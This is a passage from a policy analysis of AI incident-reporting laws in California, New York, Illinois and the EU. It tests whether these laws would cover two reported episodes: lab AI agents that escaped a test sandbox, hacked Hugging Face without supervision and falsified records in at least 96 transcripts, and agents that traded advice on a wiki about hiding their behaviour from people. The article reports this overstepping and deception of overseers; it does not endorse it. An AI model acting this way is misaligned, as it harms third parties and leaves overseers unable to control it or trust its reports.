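| What the public sees | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymous yearly totals from 2028 | Nothing by default |
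| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the most serious risks | No protection of its own | The EU's general whistleblower law applies |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's law lacks whistleblower protection, though earlier drafts included it.

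Article 55 of the AI Act only requires reports "without undue delay". The fixed European deadlines, which Nolan attributes to that article, are in the code. A lab has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. It goes further than the other two by making labs hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, the Daily Herald reports.

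The public can read some of the documents SB 53 requires, but those documents cover models, not incidents. When a large lab releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and follow its own published safety framework. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law by not publishing assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. If the allegation is right, OpenAI could owe a penalty for not publishing those assessments, but not for staying silent about the German wiki.

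### Would these laws have covered the breach and the wiki?

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan after the wiki story broke that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". California's law contains four tests, and an event that meets any one of them is a critical safety incident:

| Test in SB 53 | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
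|---|---|---|
| Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a person is hurt or killed | No | No |
| A catastrophe happens: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No | No |
| The lab loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed | Loss of control, but no injury | No injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable | Probably not |

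State officials decided the breach met none of these. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

He may have decided too early. The fourth test depends on deception, and on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, METR and Redwood reported that agents had falsified their records in at least 96 transcripts.

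California's AI law makes an exception only for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests hacking, so the exception probably doesn't apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives it as another reason why OpenAI had nothing to report.

The remaining question is whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law's wording supports either answer. A prosecutor could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents attacked another company without supervision and some of them faked their records. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to pass a test and did little damage.

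The wiki case is easier, and Johnston is almost certainly right about it. The agents swapped advice on hiding their behaviour from people, which is a kind of deception, but it's hard to connect posts on a dormant programming site with a billion dollars of damage. Johnston is also right about how California applied its law to the breach, though the law's wording is more open to interpretation than he suggested. The outcomes would probably be similar under New York's law because it uses the same definition of catastrophic risk.

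The European code applies more clearly to the breach because it explicitly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. However, the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The research model that did most of the hacking never went on sale, but GPT-5.6 Sol had been on sale since 9 July. A duty to report the wiki is doubtful even in Europe.

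A broader definition could have made a difference in July. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal software service, which staff found on 5 July, had counted as an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even under New York's deadline, a regulator would have had only three days to understand the report and act on it, at a time when OpenAI itself believed it had fixed the problem.

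### Reports that labs are known to have filed

OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the wiki is the only report under any of these laws that an authority has publicly confirmed. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, according to Nolan. Treating the two differently makes sense for a company that wants to limit publicity, because the Commission keeps reports confidential and members of Congress usually publish what they get.

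An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the Hugging Face breach, KQED reports. That partly answers one of the questions Representative Greg Casar complained about, but OpenAI didn't say which bodies it contacted, and the contact may have been voluntary.

In California, outsiders can't tell whether any lab has filed a report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential portal where labs and members of the public can submit reports, and SB 53 exempts those reports from public-records requests. The state may pass them to lawmakers and the governor, but companies' trade secrets may still be blacked out, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it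 was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The state's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymous, aggregated information, so a total of zero could mean that no lab had a qualifying incident, or that labs had some and didn't report them.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI states that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have been hiding some of the others, still investigating them, or treating them as too minor to publish.

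The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says the company handed over mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

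The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The unfair-competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so a court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to match the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the nuisance claim could matter more, because it lets a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

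### Which employees can speak up?

SB 53 protects lab employees who report serious dangers, but only if they are "covered employees," meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

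The whistleblower protections in California's AI law might not cover an engineer who builds training environments and notices something alarming. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Employees the AI law doesn't cover still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That law helps less when a lab has done something dangerous but legal, such as staying silent about the wiki.

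If an employee who qualifies for protection shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the lab has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. Large labs must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

The three safety staff whom OpenAI fired around 1 October may well have been covered employees. But two of them say OpenAI objected to how they had talked to METR and other outside safety organisations. The law's list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators, even those the lab has invited in. Adding approved evaluators to the list would fix this gap without protecting leaks to competitors or the press.

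### Confidential reports and lighter treatment

A lab will report more readily if reporting does it less harm. Confidentiality and lighter penalties for prompt reporting both reduce that harm, and American aviation has used them together for decades.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author unless the report describes a crime or an accident.

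The system also helps a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers in some other way. If the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the FAA can still record the violation but generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The mistake must have been accidental, and the pilot must not have had another violation in the previous five years. These conditions stop people from using reports to keep breaking the rules without punishment.

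California's SB 53 does almost the opposite. The regulator learns which lab had the incident, while the public sees only totals, with no account of what happened. The law offers no reduced penalty for prompt reporting and doesn't stop the state from using a report as evidence. A lab's lawyers would therefore treat a report much like any other admission, even though the public can't read it.

The aviation model would need changes to work for AI. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so removing a name usually hides who was involved. There are only a few frontier labs, so an account of agents breaking into a platform for sharing AI models would identify OpenAI even with its name removed. Excluding crimes and accidents would also leave out the most serious cases, possibly including the Hugging Face breach.

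It would suit near misses better. For example, if an on-call employee who saw OpenAI's alert on 27 June had been able to send a protected report to an outside body, other labs could have learned of the problem without knowing where it had happened. The FAA also has a separate programme for companies, under which an airline can avoid a fine if it discovers its own violation, reports it before the FAA finds out and corrects it.

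### Penalties for leaving things out

A lab can file a report and still omit the worst part, as Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did in 2023. On 2 October, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described the crash but not the dragging.

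Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was small for a company of its size. It agreed to pay the safety agency $1.5 million in September 2024. That November it admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It also paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise more. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the car's safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition.

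The case against Cruise was possible because a federal order required detailed crash reports and later updates, so an omission was a violation. SB 53 requires much less. A report must give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the lab was using the model internally. A lab that learns more afterwards may amend its report but doesn't have to. OpenAI's post of 21 July left out the takeover of its internal service, but it would probably have satisfied most of those requirements.

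The fine also has to be large enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding a failure. If a lab expects reporting to cost C, and a hidden failure has probability p of coming out, the fine must exceed C/p. Suppose p is 10%. If a confidential report costs $1 million in staff time and legal risk, the fine must exceed $10 million. If a public report costs $20 million because customers leave, the fine must exceed $200 million.

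These figures are invented, and they leave out the damage to a lab's reputation from being exposed. But they show why confidential reporting can work with smaller fines. They also suggest that California's maximum of $1 million is too low by itself. OpenAI was spending that much every two days to search its old records. Only the European penalty is clearly large enough to worry a frontier lab, since 3% of a $50 billion turnover is $1.5 billion.

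A fine for not reporting still does nothing about failures that a lab never looked for.

### What a stock-market listing adds

A listed company has to report serious cyber incidents to investors, and anyone can read the report. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, the company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. It has to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The US attorney general can allow a delay if publication would endanger national security or public safety.

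The rule has applied to Meta and to Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the start, and to Anthropic since its listing on 19 November 2026. It doesn't apply to OpenAI.

The rule fits AI failures badly, because it protects investors in the company and not the people its agents harm. An incident counts only if it endangers the company's own systems or the information on them. The rule could therefore cover agents that take over a lab's internal network and read its passwords, but it probably doesn't cover agents that break into somebody else's database, as Anthropic's did. A very large company can also argue that a break-in at a small one isn't important to the large company's investors. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, so the company has some control over the deadline, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding.

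The ban on misleading investors may affect labs more. In October 2024, the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew hackers had already stolen its data. That may be why Anthropic's prospectus admits that its safeguards "have been" circumvented, rather than only warning that they could be.

A listing also gives employees another place to report concerns. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, and federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud on investors. An Anthropic employee who believes the company has misled shareholders about a failure can therefore report it with legal protection, even if they fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee.

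### Proposals to require more

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models still in training or testing and requiring labs to monitor those models for serious incidents. The company had fought a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it supported SB 53 only after he signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

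OpenAI's proposed definition would count only behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, The Next Web reports. That covers the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had already disclosed, and probably the Medicare portal. It doesn't cover the German wiki, because anyone could edit the site and it held nothing confidential. The proposal would therefore have let OpenAI keep quiet about the wiki case, which it was withholding at the time.

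Still, the proposal improves on SB 53, which requires labs to report incidents only if they involve deaths, injuries or a risk of catastrophe. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed the request, though he found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents 18 days earlier.

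The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted there was time to act on it. Newsom then ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He is probably right, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, although the incident also had to increase the risk of critical harm.

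In October, Australia's government was considering a duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told a parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome one, Information Age reports. Supporting a duty in principle commits a lab to little, because how much it must reveal depends on how the law defines an incident and what the penalties are. A duty modelled on OpenAI's Californian proposal would cover the Medicare breach but could miss much of what OpenAI calls agent spam.

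By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would also put government evaluators inside labs and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability alone could encourage labs to hide failures, but on-site evaluators would make that harder.

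The labs say they want federal rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has called for a national law with mandatory safety standards, The Next Web reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and evaluators inside labs in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The White House is the main obstacle. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit. The administration has also been trying to stop states from passing their own AI laws.
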